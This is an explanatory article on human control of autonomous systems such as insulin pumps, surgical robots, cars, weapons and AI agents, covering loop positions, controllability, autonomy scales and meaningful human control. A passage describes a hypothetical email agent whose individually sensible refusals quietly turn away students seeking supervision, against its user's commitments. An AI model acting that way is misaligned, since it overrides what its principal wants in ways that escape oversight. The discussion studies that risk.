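# Human control and oversight of autonomous AI systems in bioethics and policy

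## What it means for a person to control an autonomous system

Bioethics, engineering and law all study human control of autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts on a task for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include insulin pumps, surgical robots, driverless cars, certain weapons, and AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. People in these fields ask who should be able to direct, correct or stop these machines, how anyone can do so in practice, and who is responsible for harm when nobody was able to do so.

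Most ethical codes and many laws require a human to stay in control. Often they require human oversight, which means monitoring, checking, overriding or stopping a system. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) describe oversight as a prominent theme across guidelines for responsible AI, but complain that readers can interpret it in quite different ways. Part of the trouble is that engineers, ergonomists, car makers and medical-device regulators each define "control" differently for their own purposes.

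### One pump and four places for a person

A closed-loop insulin pump illustrates most of the distinctions. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin does damage over years, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, a fall in glucose that may lead to unconsciousness the same night. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) describes three components: a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm on a phone or on the pump, and the pump. The sensor takes a reading, the algorithm computes a dose, the pump delivers it, and the next reading shows the effect. Roboticists call this a sense-decide-act cycle, and it repeats every 5 to 10 minutes in the approved systems that *Closed-loop therapy* reviews.

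A person is *in the loop* when they must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. An insulin pump user who had to confirm every adjustment would do so 144 to 288 times a day, including overnight, which rules out this arrangement for background insulin. Users are still in the loop at mealtimes, because all the approved systems are "hybrid" and require them to tell the pump about a meal. With nearly all of these systems, they must also count the carbohydrates.

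Between meals the user is *on the loop*, meaning that the pump acts by itself while the user watches the readings and can intervene. Methnani and colleagues point out that a supervisor in this position has to stay aware of the system and its surroundings and trust the system about as much as it deserves, since people who trust too much rarely step in and people who trust too little step in too often.

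A person *in command* oversees the system as a whole rather than each cycle of its operation. The doctor and patient choose the pump, set its glucose target, and review a month of readings to judge whether it is working, but they don't decide individual doses.

A person who is asleep while an automated insulin pump adjusts their dose is *out of the loop*. Methnani and colleagues defend leaving people out of the loop when they lack the local knowledge, expertise or reaction time to respond well, as when a car overrides its driver to avoid a collision. A "fully" closed-loop pump would also leave the user out of the loop at meals. Specialists still dispute what "fully closed-loop" covers, and according to *Fully closed-loop systems*, every commercial device works best when the user enters some information about carbohydrates.

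So one person using one device can occupy all four places in a day. Whether an insulin pump "has a human in the loop" depends on which function is meant and the time of day.

Whether the pump is autonomous or only automated depends on the source. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) report that "automatic" commonly refers to simple mechanical responses, "automated" to more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" to machines with some ability to learn. By that usage, a pump with a fixed dosing algorithm is automated. Firlej and Taeihagh doubt that these boundaries hold in practice, so they place machines along a spectrum according to how often the machine needs an operator, how well it copes with uncertain surroundings and how it responds to the decisions its task requires. For questions of control, whether a machine runs unattended,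 as a pump does when it doses a sleeping person, seems to matter more than whether it can learn.

### Senses of controllability

The most exact definition comes from control engineering. A system's state is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment, and the system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a paper on remotely driven cars, cite a version of this definition. For linear systems there is a simple test. Write the system as

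$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

where $x$ is the state, with $n$ entries, and $u$ is the input. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes when left alone, and $B$ describes where the input enters. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

$$[\,B \;\; AB \;\; A^2B \;\; \cdots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

has rank $n$, meaning that its columns span all $n$ dimensions of the state. $B$ holds the directions in which the input pushes directly. $AB$ holds the directions in which the system's own dynamics then carry that push, and so on.

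The pump gives an example with two variables. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* contains a linear model with five: glucose, two for insulin and two for carbohydrate on its way through the stomach and gut. Leave out the meals, merge the two insulin variables, and measure everything as a departure from a steady baseline. Glucose $x_1$ and insulin $x_2$ remain:

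$$\dot{x}_1 = -p_1x_1 - p_2x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -\tfrac{1}{p_4}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{p_4}u$$

Here $p_1$ is the rate at which the liver brings glucose back to baseline, $p_2$ is the patient's sensitivity to insulin, and $p_4$ is the time insulin takes to act. The pump has no direct effect on glucose, so the first entry of $B$ is zero:

$$[\,B \;\; AB\,] = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -p_2/p_4 \\ 1/p_4 & -1/p_4^2 \end{bmatrix}$$

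The determinant is $p_2/p_4^2$. As long as $p_2$ is not zero, the rank is 2 and the pump can steer glucose through insulin. If the patient's body did not respond to insulin at all, $p_2$ would be zero, the rank would drop to 1, and no dose would change glucose.

The system fails the controllability test when the model includes meals. Insulin has no effect on food in the stomach or gut, so with insulin as the only input the five-variable model has rank 3. The pump can only react to a meal, and the insulin it delivers works slowly. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* gives this as the reason for having users announce meals and dose for them by hand.

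The rank condition also places no limit on the input, which may be arbitrarily large or negative, but a real pump cannot remove insulin. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) accounts for this by restricting infusion to between zero and a maximum. Its main theorem guarantees that glucose stays within a safe range, but only if meals stay below a known size, estimation errors are bounded, the patient starts close enough to target and a set of feasibility conditions holds. When there is too much insulin in the body, the most the controller can do is cut the infusion to zero. Some experimental designs add glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Without it, the pump can pass the textbook test in its two-variable form and still be unable to reverse an overdose, whereas the user can raise their glucose by drinking juice.

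This mathematics doesn't require a person, since the input $u$ can come from a hand, a timer or another computer. Ergonomists, by contrast, begin with the user. The ISO 9241 standard, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, defines an interactive system as controllable if it lets the user keep control of the interface and the interaction, including speed and sequence. A pump with a menu that times out halfway through a meal entry does badly by this definition, even if its algorithm regulates glucose well.

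In vehicle safety, controllability refers to the share of drivers or other road users who could avoid harm when a vehicle malfunctions. Engineers who apply ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, estimate this share for malfunctions such as sudden unwanted braking. Class C0 is for hazards that are controllable in general. In class C1, at least 99 per cent of people could usually cope; in C2, between 90 and 99 per cent; in C3, fewer than 90 per cent. The engineers then combine the class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the situation arises to determine how strict the safety requirements must be. Controllability in this sense describes a population facing a hazard. A similar measure would be useful for insulin pumps, such as the share of users who wake to the alarm and treat low blood sugar in time, but it cannot be determined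 by examining the pump's algorithm.

RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, classifies medical devices by the user's opportunity to intervene. Under direct control, the device performs a task and then waits for the user to act. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts by itself, but the user can step in. Under no control, the user cannot step in soon enough to matter, and the chapter calls only these devices "autonomous". This definition does not depend on whether a device learns. A device that learns would not be autonomous if it had a prompt and usable override, while a crude device would be if it moved too fast for anybody to stop.

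RAPS does not always treat the absence of control as a defect. It gives the example of an eye surgery robot, where taking the human out of the loop may be safer because a person decides too slowly and knows too little about the state of the device when intervening. The surgeon then supervises from outside the loop, through continuous oversight and periodic review of results, for individual patients or groups.

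### What the AI standard adds

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification specifically for AI. It defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

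The first condition is an addition, because control engineers treat the ability to work out a system's state from its outputs as a separate property, observability, and a system can be controllable without being observable, or the reverse. A human supervisor needs both, because an override is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. ISO/IEC also discusses the transfer of control at length: who releases which controls, who takes them over, how much time and other resources the handover takes, and what either side may be uncertain about during it. The older definitions mostly assume that someone already has control.

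Under TS 8200, a "controller" is an authorised human *or another external agent*. A monitoring program that can read an AI agent's state and halt it would therefore satisfy both conditions with no human involved. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which seems right, since controllability makes oversight possible but does not provide it.

A remotely driven car can be controllable in one sense but not in another. Suppose the radio link drops while an operator is guiding the car through roadworks. The steering and brakes still work, and suitable inputs would still take the car where it should go, so it is as controllable as before in the control engineer's sense. But the remote driver has completely lost control of it. Brettin and colleagues define loss of controllability in the driver's sense, as no longer being able to interact with the vehicle to reach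 a desired location.

A car could brake automatically when the connection fails, but in earlier simulations several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road can be unsafe when another car is behind. Since nobody can guarantee the connection, they propose to permit remote driving only where the car can carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" without the operator, using its own view of its surroundings. TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as an *unsafe* state in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. By that definition, a car that has lost its driver but can bring itself safely to a halt is not out of control. The remote driver's control therefore depends on the car having some autonomy.

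### How people grade autonomy

The best-known scale goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who drew it up with William Verplank in 1978 for the division of decisions between a person and a computer. In the form that later writers usually reproduce, the computer:

1. offers no help;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out the suggestion if the person approves;
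6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. informs the person only if asked;
9. informs the person only if the computer so decides;
10. decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its size on the scale suggests, because a distracted supervisor who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6.

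Sheridan later helped to revise the idea. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers need to choose a level for each function. The hybrid pump is highly automated in sensing, analysis and delivery at all hours, but its decisions are highly automated only between meals and much less so at dinner. Guidance for medical electrical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, similarly grades a device on whether it generates, selects, executes and monitors options, as *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains.

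Researchers in surgery nevertheless settled on a single scale, following the precedent of the levels for self-driving cars. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a version that starts at Level 1 to classify the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 such robots.

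| Level (Yang and colleagues) | Who does what | Example | Robots in Lee and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | Teleoperated robot | Level not used |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control; the robot guides or steadies | Limits on where a tool can move | 42 (86%) |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task, monitors it and intervenes as needed | Suturing along a line the surgeon has marked | 4 (8%) |
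| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the surgeon selects or approves one | Bone milling to a patient-specific plan | 3 (6%) |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | No human needed | A "robotic surgeon" | 0 |

The Level 2 suturing robot exists, but only in research. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot joined sections of intestine in four pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. The surgeon is in the loop when choosing where the suture goes and on the loop while the needle moves. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* that nobody has reached full autonomy, the highest level.

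Experts assign the same surgical robots to different levels of autonomy. By the 2017 definitions, a teleoperated robot is at Level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* accordingly puts most commercial systems there. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts the da Vinci, the leading system in that specialty, at Level 1, while also stating that the surgeon controls its every movement. Lee and colleagues class a bone-milling robot as Level 3. *Surgery 4.0* classes robotic bone milling as Level 4, together with laser eye surgery, and if that is right, Level 4 has been in ordinary clinical use for years. The disagreement appears to be over whether the level should depend on who does the cutting or who approved the plan. A milling robot scores high on the first criterion and lower on the second, and a single number has to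 favour one of them without showing which.

An overall score also conceals risk. Lee and colleagues place three robots at Level 3, including one that harvests hair follicles for transplants, while robots that surgeons use inside the chest are mostly at Level 1. They accept that risk depends on the procedure and that their levels do not capture it. The same difficulty arises with weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh compare the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which detects targets by itself but does not move or fire by itself, with precision-guided munitions, which move and trigger by themselves towards a target that a person chose. An overall score might put the two side by side, even though they leave different decisions to a person.

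A fixed level also does not suit a machine that changes level as it works. Methnani and colleagues recommend such machines, which they describe as having "variable autonomy", so that a person can take over some functions or hand them back as conditions change. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic doubt. They agree with David Kaber, a fellow specialist, that models of this type, which rest on a theory of how people process information, may not describe what operators of complex systems do. A more detailed description would be more useful. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgeon-controlled robotics, recommends stating for each automated function where it may operate, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who may override it and who is accountable.

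News reports also confuse autonomy with remote operation. In July 2026 the *New York Sun* published *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026). Surgeons were controlling the robots' movements from elsewhere, which is Level 0 under the 2017 definitions.

### Where "human in the loop" comes from

The "loop" in "human in the loop" probably first referred to the control engineer's feedback cycle of measuring and adjusting. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace three later traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, they are someone who authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, they are a person who supplies labels or feedback that the system learns from.

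Mitchell and colleagues argue that catching mistakes, authorising actions and providing feedback for training have now merged in the user of an AI agent. When a coding agent requests permission to delete some files, the programmer is supposed to notice if the deletion is a mistake and is also consenting to it, and the click may later serve as training data. Catching a mistake requires knowledge and time. Authorising an act requires the standing to do so, and perhaps a willingness to answer for it. Feedback for training requires none of these, and a company can collect it from people who will never learn what the system later did.

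Methnani and colleagues note that in discussions of technology and society, "the loop" has also expanded to cover a system's whole life, from development to deployment and beyond. In that sense, the engineer who tested the insulin pump is in the loop. Firlej and Taeihagh would call this indirect control, in contrast to direct control over a machine in operation. Diabetes specialists still use the engineering sense, in which a loop becomes more fully closed as the patient does less. A hospital or legislature that requires "a human in the loop" may therefore get a nurse who approves each dose, a technician who watches a screen, or a contractor who labelled glucose traces two years earlier.

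Methnani and colleagues argue that a person's presence may not be enough for control, because that person can lack the information to influence a decision rationally, or have power over one part of a system but not the part that matters. They adopt a stricter standard from the philosophical literature, called meaningful human control. It requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons and that its actions be traceable to someone who knows of their responsibility and accepts it.

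## Meaningful human control: responding to human reasons and tracing outcomes to people

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons, but his group said little about what such control required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a theory of it from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Other researchers have since applied their account to cars, surgical robots, hiring software and AI agents. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the wider concept, counted 59 passages that endorsed it as a guiding principle, 6 that criticised it and 103 that took no position.

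### Why presence and causal influence are not enough

A person can be present in a process, and even indispensable to it, without being in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an example from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which an operator's job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. The operator is in the loop, since nothing happens until they press, but they do not know what the light means and have no other way to affect the outcome.

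Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, illustrates how air forces already work with the example of a fighter pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, other people have chosen and vetted the target, estimated the harm to civilians and selected GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies within range of the compound, and the onboard computer suggests when to release a bomb. The pilot authorises the release, and the bomb then guides itself. The pilot cannot see the target or check the estimate of civilian harm. Umbrello concludes that the pilot controls the aircraft and the release, but not in a sufficiently meaningful way. Meaningful control should be sought in the military organisation as a whole.

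Acting deliberately and making a large difference may not be enough either, because a person can do both while lacking the psychological capacity to respond well or while misjudging what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a rule that merely names somebody as responsible for a machine could be unfair to that person and hard to enforce in court. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes controllers in this position, who remain technically in the loop or legally liable but can no longer steer the machine because it decides so fast and on so much information.

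### Guidance control

Philosophers have long disputed whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists believe they can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory because it does not base responsibility on a uniquely human power to escape causation. If responsibility did depend on such a power, handing any decision to a machine might remove human responsibility for it.

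They chose the theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. For this, the mechanism that led to the action, meaning the process by which the person came to decide and act, must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be the person's own.

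A mechanism is responsive to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, accept that they ought to go out, and still be unable to leave the house. Their mechanism is not responsive to reasons because it would keep them indoors however good the reason for going out. The other circumstances are considered only to show how the actual mechanism is disposed to work, so the person need not have been able to bring them about.

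Ownership means that the person has taken responsibility for the mechanism. They believe, on the basis of evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to them for this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person fails this condition, even if their behaviour is highly responsive to reasons, because the reasons are somebody else's.

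Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on mechanisms inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines, citing philosophers who argue that tools can form part of human thinking. If an autonomous system is part of the mechanism through which people act, one can ask whether the people and machines together respond to reasons, and whether anyone owns that mechanism.

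### Tracking

They use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define "responsive" more exactly. Suppose you are watching Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and you leave to make coffee when Federer is close to winning. You come back, see him serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is the champion. But rain had stopped play while you were out, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The match later resumed and Federer won. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, yet it does not seem to be knowledge.

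Nozick's explanation is that the belief does not track the fact. For someone to know that $P$, it must be true that $P$, they must believe it, and two further conditions must hold:

$$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(P), \qquad P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B(P)$$

Here $B(P)$ means that the person believes $P$, and the boxed arrow means "if this were the case, then that would be the case". The arrow covers other possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. The Wimbledon belief fails the condition on the left, because you would still have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost.

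Suppose a commander uses a sensor system to check whether there are children at a target. The system tracks this fact if it would report children when they were there and not when they were absent. This links the facts to the commander's beliefs. Meaningful control also requires a link from the commander's reasons to the weapon's behaviour. If the target held no children but young men carrying explosives, the commander might have reason to attack, and the weapon's behaviour would have to change accordingly.

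Under the tracking condition, a system is under meaningful human control only if it demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the effects. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. A probabilistic system can still meet the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

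A system can seem to track something when it does not. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, an image classifier correctly sorts every new photograph of wolves and huskies. But most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier has learned to detect snow. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf. A perfect score on ordinary photographs is therefore poor evidence of tracking, and a tester would have to change the background while keeping the animal the same.

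They also cite a British ship's defence system in the Falklands War that classified an incoming Argentine Exocet missile as friendly, because Exocets were French and France was an ally. The history is doubtful, since the Royal Navy acquired the system they name, Goalkeeper, only after that war, but the example works as a hypothetical. The system tracked the type of missile when it should have tracked who had launched it. The commanders used it to shoot down enemy missiles, so by getting this fact wrong it also failed to respond to their reason for using it.

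### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at the time. We still hold the driver responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers say the responsibility "traces" back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people and machines. For example, modern airliners have collision-avoidance systems that can make the aircraft swerve. Pilots can override the system but should normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. Before flying, a pilot has a duty to check, or have someone else check, that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. If the pilot neglects this check and later cannot avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to that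 neglect. If the pilot reasonably relied on a designer or inspector who did a poor job, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

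Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for how it is used, because they assume that commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. No one means any harm, and the group as a whole meets both requirements, but no single person does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly answer for the harm.

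A rule making the commander responsible would not close the gap, because the commander would still misunderstand the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would need to assess before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently assess all of this, and recommend better training as well as better rules.

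The tracing condition is vague about how much the responsible person must understand. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that it could be enough to know how a system typically behaves, or it could take expert knowledge of the system's inner workings. Kozlovski thinks the vagueness is deliberate, so that the condition can fit different settings. Even so, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, nobody could have satisfied the condition simply by declaring the safety driver responsible. The driver would have needed the right training and a car that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

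### Control does not guarantee good conduct

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad ones, and to the features of the battlefield that the commander cares about. The attack can also be traced to someone who understands the weapon and is plainly culpable.

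On their view, then, meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues agree that it does not stop people from knowingly designing or running a system unethically. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies the concept to emergency management, adds that it does not imply that human judgement is always better than a machine's. A legislature that required only meaningful control would make it easier to convict the commander, but it would need other rules to make the attack unlawful.

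### Highly autonomous and under control

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, a military lawyer, replied that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will send such weapons only where they will behave as intended, and that this is enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller does not have to be close to the effect in space or time. But they agree with the critics about the robots of 2018, which could not reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, and they do not think existing procedures would be enough for future weapons.

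Their example from road traffic is less contentious. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists can still be under meaningful control if road builders give it a separate lane. The lane brings the car's behaviour into line with people's reasons without changing the car or adding a driver. Closed-loop insulin pumps probably meet both conditions while their users sleep. The pump adjusts the dose according to glucose readings to reach a target that doctor and patient agreed on, and the doctor knows the pump's limits and is responsible for prescribing it. Waking the user to confirm every adjustment would add little control. The bomber pilot, by contrast, takes part in the attack from start to finish but has much less meaningful control. Umbrello concludes that more autonomy may in some cases allow more control.

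Wood (2026) goes further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that people can control even weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, by setting targeting parameters and operational limits beforehand. In his view, a weapon used this way extends the will of the person who deploys it, unlike "will-offloading" systems. He assumes throughout that states and companies act in good faith and try to obey the law. His argument also seems to depend on how well the people who set the limits can predict what the weapon will encounter, and Saxon's general may not have that knowledge.

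### Whose reasons, and which ones

The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose, so the reasons could belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator. They suggest that a self-driving car should always comply with the traffic rules and sometimes with unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not with a driver's private interpretation of either. They accept that two people who agree on the condition could still disagree about which norms matter, and therefore about whether a given car meets it.

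Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action, and Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later placed them on a scale from proximal to distal. When a car steers right, the proximal reason may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway, and the more distal ones may be to get home safely, sleep well and do a good job the next day. A car can respond perfectly to the proximal reasons and still fail to respond to the distal ones, for instance if it gets its passenger home fast when the passenger wanted to get home safely.

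AI agents make this kind of failure easier to miss. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. But most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern, yet no single refusal reveals it. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write down the relevant purposes, limits and considerations, and when the agent should hand a decision back, then revise these after inspecting what the agent did.

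Wood doubts that tracking moral reasons is necessary for control. Wood considers a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to suit its owner. A colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to a meeting, which gives the owner a moral reason to keep the room warm. The owner is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. It has not tracked the owner's moral reason, yet Wood insists that the owner still controls it and has simply been forgetful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the thermostat tracks what its owner wanted from it, just as the unlawful weapon tracks what the commander wanted. But almost any obedient machine would then meet the tracking condition, so the condition would add little to obedience. A stricter condition would exclude ordinary tools that we plainly control.

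*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) finds an ambiguity in the word "reason" behind this problem. A motivating reason is the reason someone acts on, which on a common view is a belief paired with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Much of the work on putting the tracking condition into practice had treated reasons as intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory only makes sense with normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons all the time but cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop.

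This correction leads to a second difficulty, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

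An agent-neutral reason applies to anyone in the circumstances. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is relative to me, but if I should visit her because it would produce a certain amount of happiness, the reason applies equally to anyone who could produce as much. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Suppose they are right, and a car responds to the reason not to hit a pedestrian. The driver, the designer and the regulator all share that reason, so we cannot identify one of them as responsible from the fact that the car responds to it.

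Veluwenkamp identifies three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility on which the account rests. Or they could use tracking to determine how the system should behave and tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, which has a further advantage. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the commander's unlawful weapon seems to fail the tracking condition because it does not respond to facts that count decisively against the attack. It would be odd if the commander escaped responsibility for that reason. If tracing is the only test of responsibility, the commander is culpable whether or not the weapon meets the tracking condition.

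Baum and colleagues try to retain both conditions. They reply that the reasons an AI agent should track belong to a person through that person's roles. The group leader has reason to protect time for these students because the leader supervises them, even if the value of mentoring is a reason for everybody. They concede that this limits the framework to cases where someone holds such a role. Tracking also seems to add little to what the role establishes, because one can tell who is responsible from who supervises the students, before examining what the agent tracks.

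Kozlovski raises another problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count. To satisfy the tracking condition, a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. But sometimes the reasons, properly weighed, do not favour a single option. Two job candidates may have such different strengths that neither is better overall, yet they are not equal. Hiring software will still rank one above the other, and no human reason explains the ranking.

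### One phrase, several purposes

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) argues that people who demand meaningful control often fail to say what they want it for. Davidovic identifies five purposes, and each leads to a different role for the human.

| Purpose | What it requires of the human role |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Whatever position prevents the most errors, which only evidence can settle |
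| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment, and enough explanation for that person to form a justified belief |
| Morality and dignity | On most accounts of dignity, a human as the final link before a death |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Affected people who understand enough to consent, object or challenge a result |
| Institutional stability | A visible human, even if only for the appearance of control |

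People also need different amounts of explanation. A user concerned only with safety may just need to know when not to trust the system, whereas a prisoner who wants to contest a risk score in a parole decision needs to know something about how the score was reached.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their conditions mainly to preserve responsibility and avoid unreasonable risks. An autonomous weapon that met both conditions would still not satisfy someone who believes that a machine should never make the final decision to kill. Davidovic's list also helps explain the disagreement between Asaro and Roorda, since a human decision just before each attack makes more sense as a way to protect dignity than as a way to identify who is responsible. These two purposes can require human involvement at different points, so a law that requires "meaningful human control" without stating its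 purpose may place people at the wrong point.

### From conditions to designs and measurements

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to relevant moral reasons" directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that designers can work on. Their two examples are a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself, and a moral domain would add the situations in which it ought to. For the hiring software, designers would have to consider the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves. People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. A car is in danger if its driver believes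 the car is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge.

The next property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability to control it. A driver whom the car alerts at the last second has authority over the car but not the ability to control it. The same may be true of a manager who approves the software's recommendations without taking any real part in the assessment. Finally, the machine's actions and human decisions should be linked in both directions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone who later investigates an outcome should be able to find the decisions behind it. This is stricter than the tracing condition of 2018 because it requires records that others can inspect.

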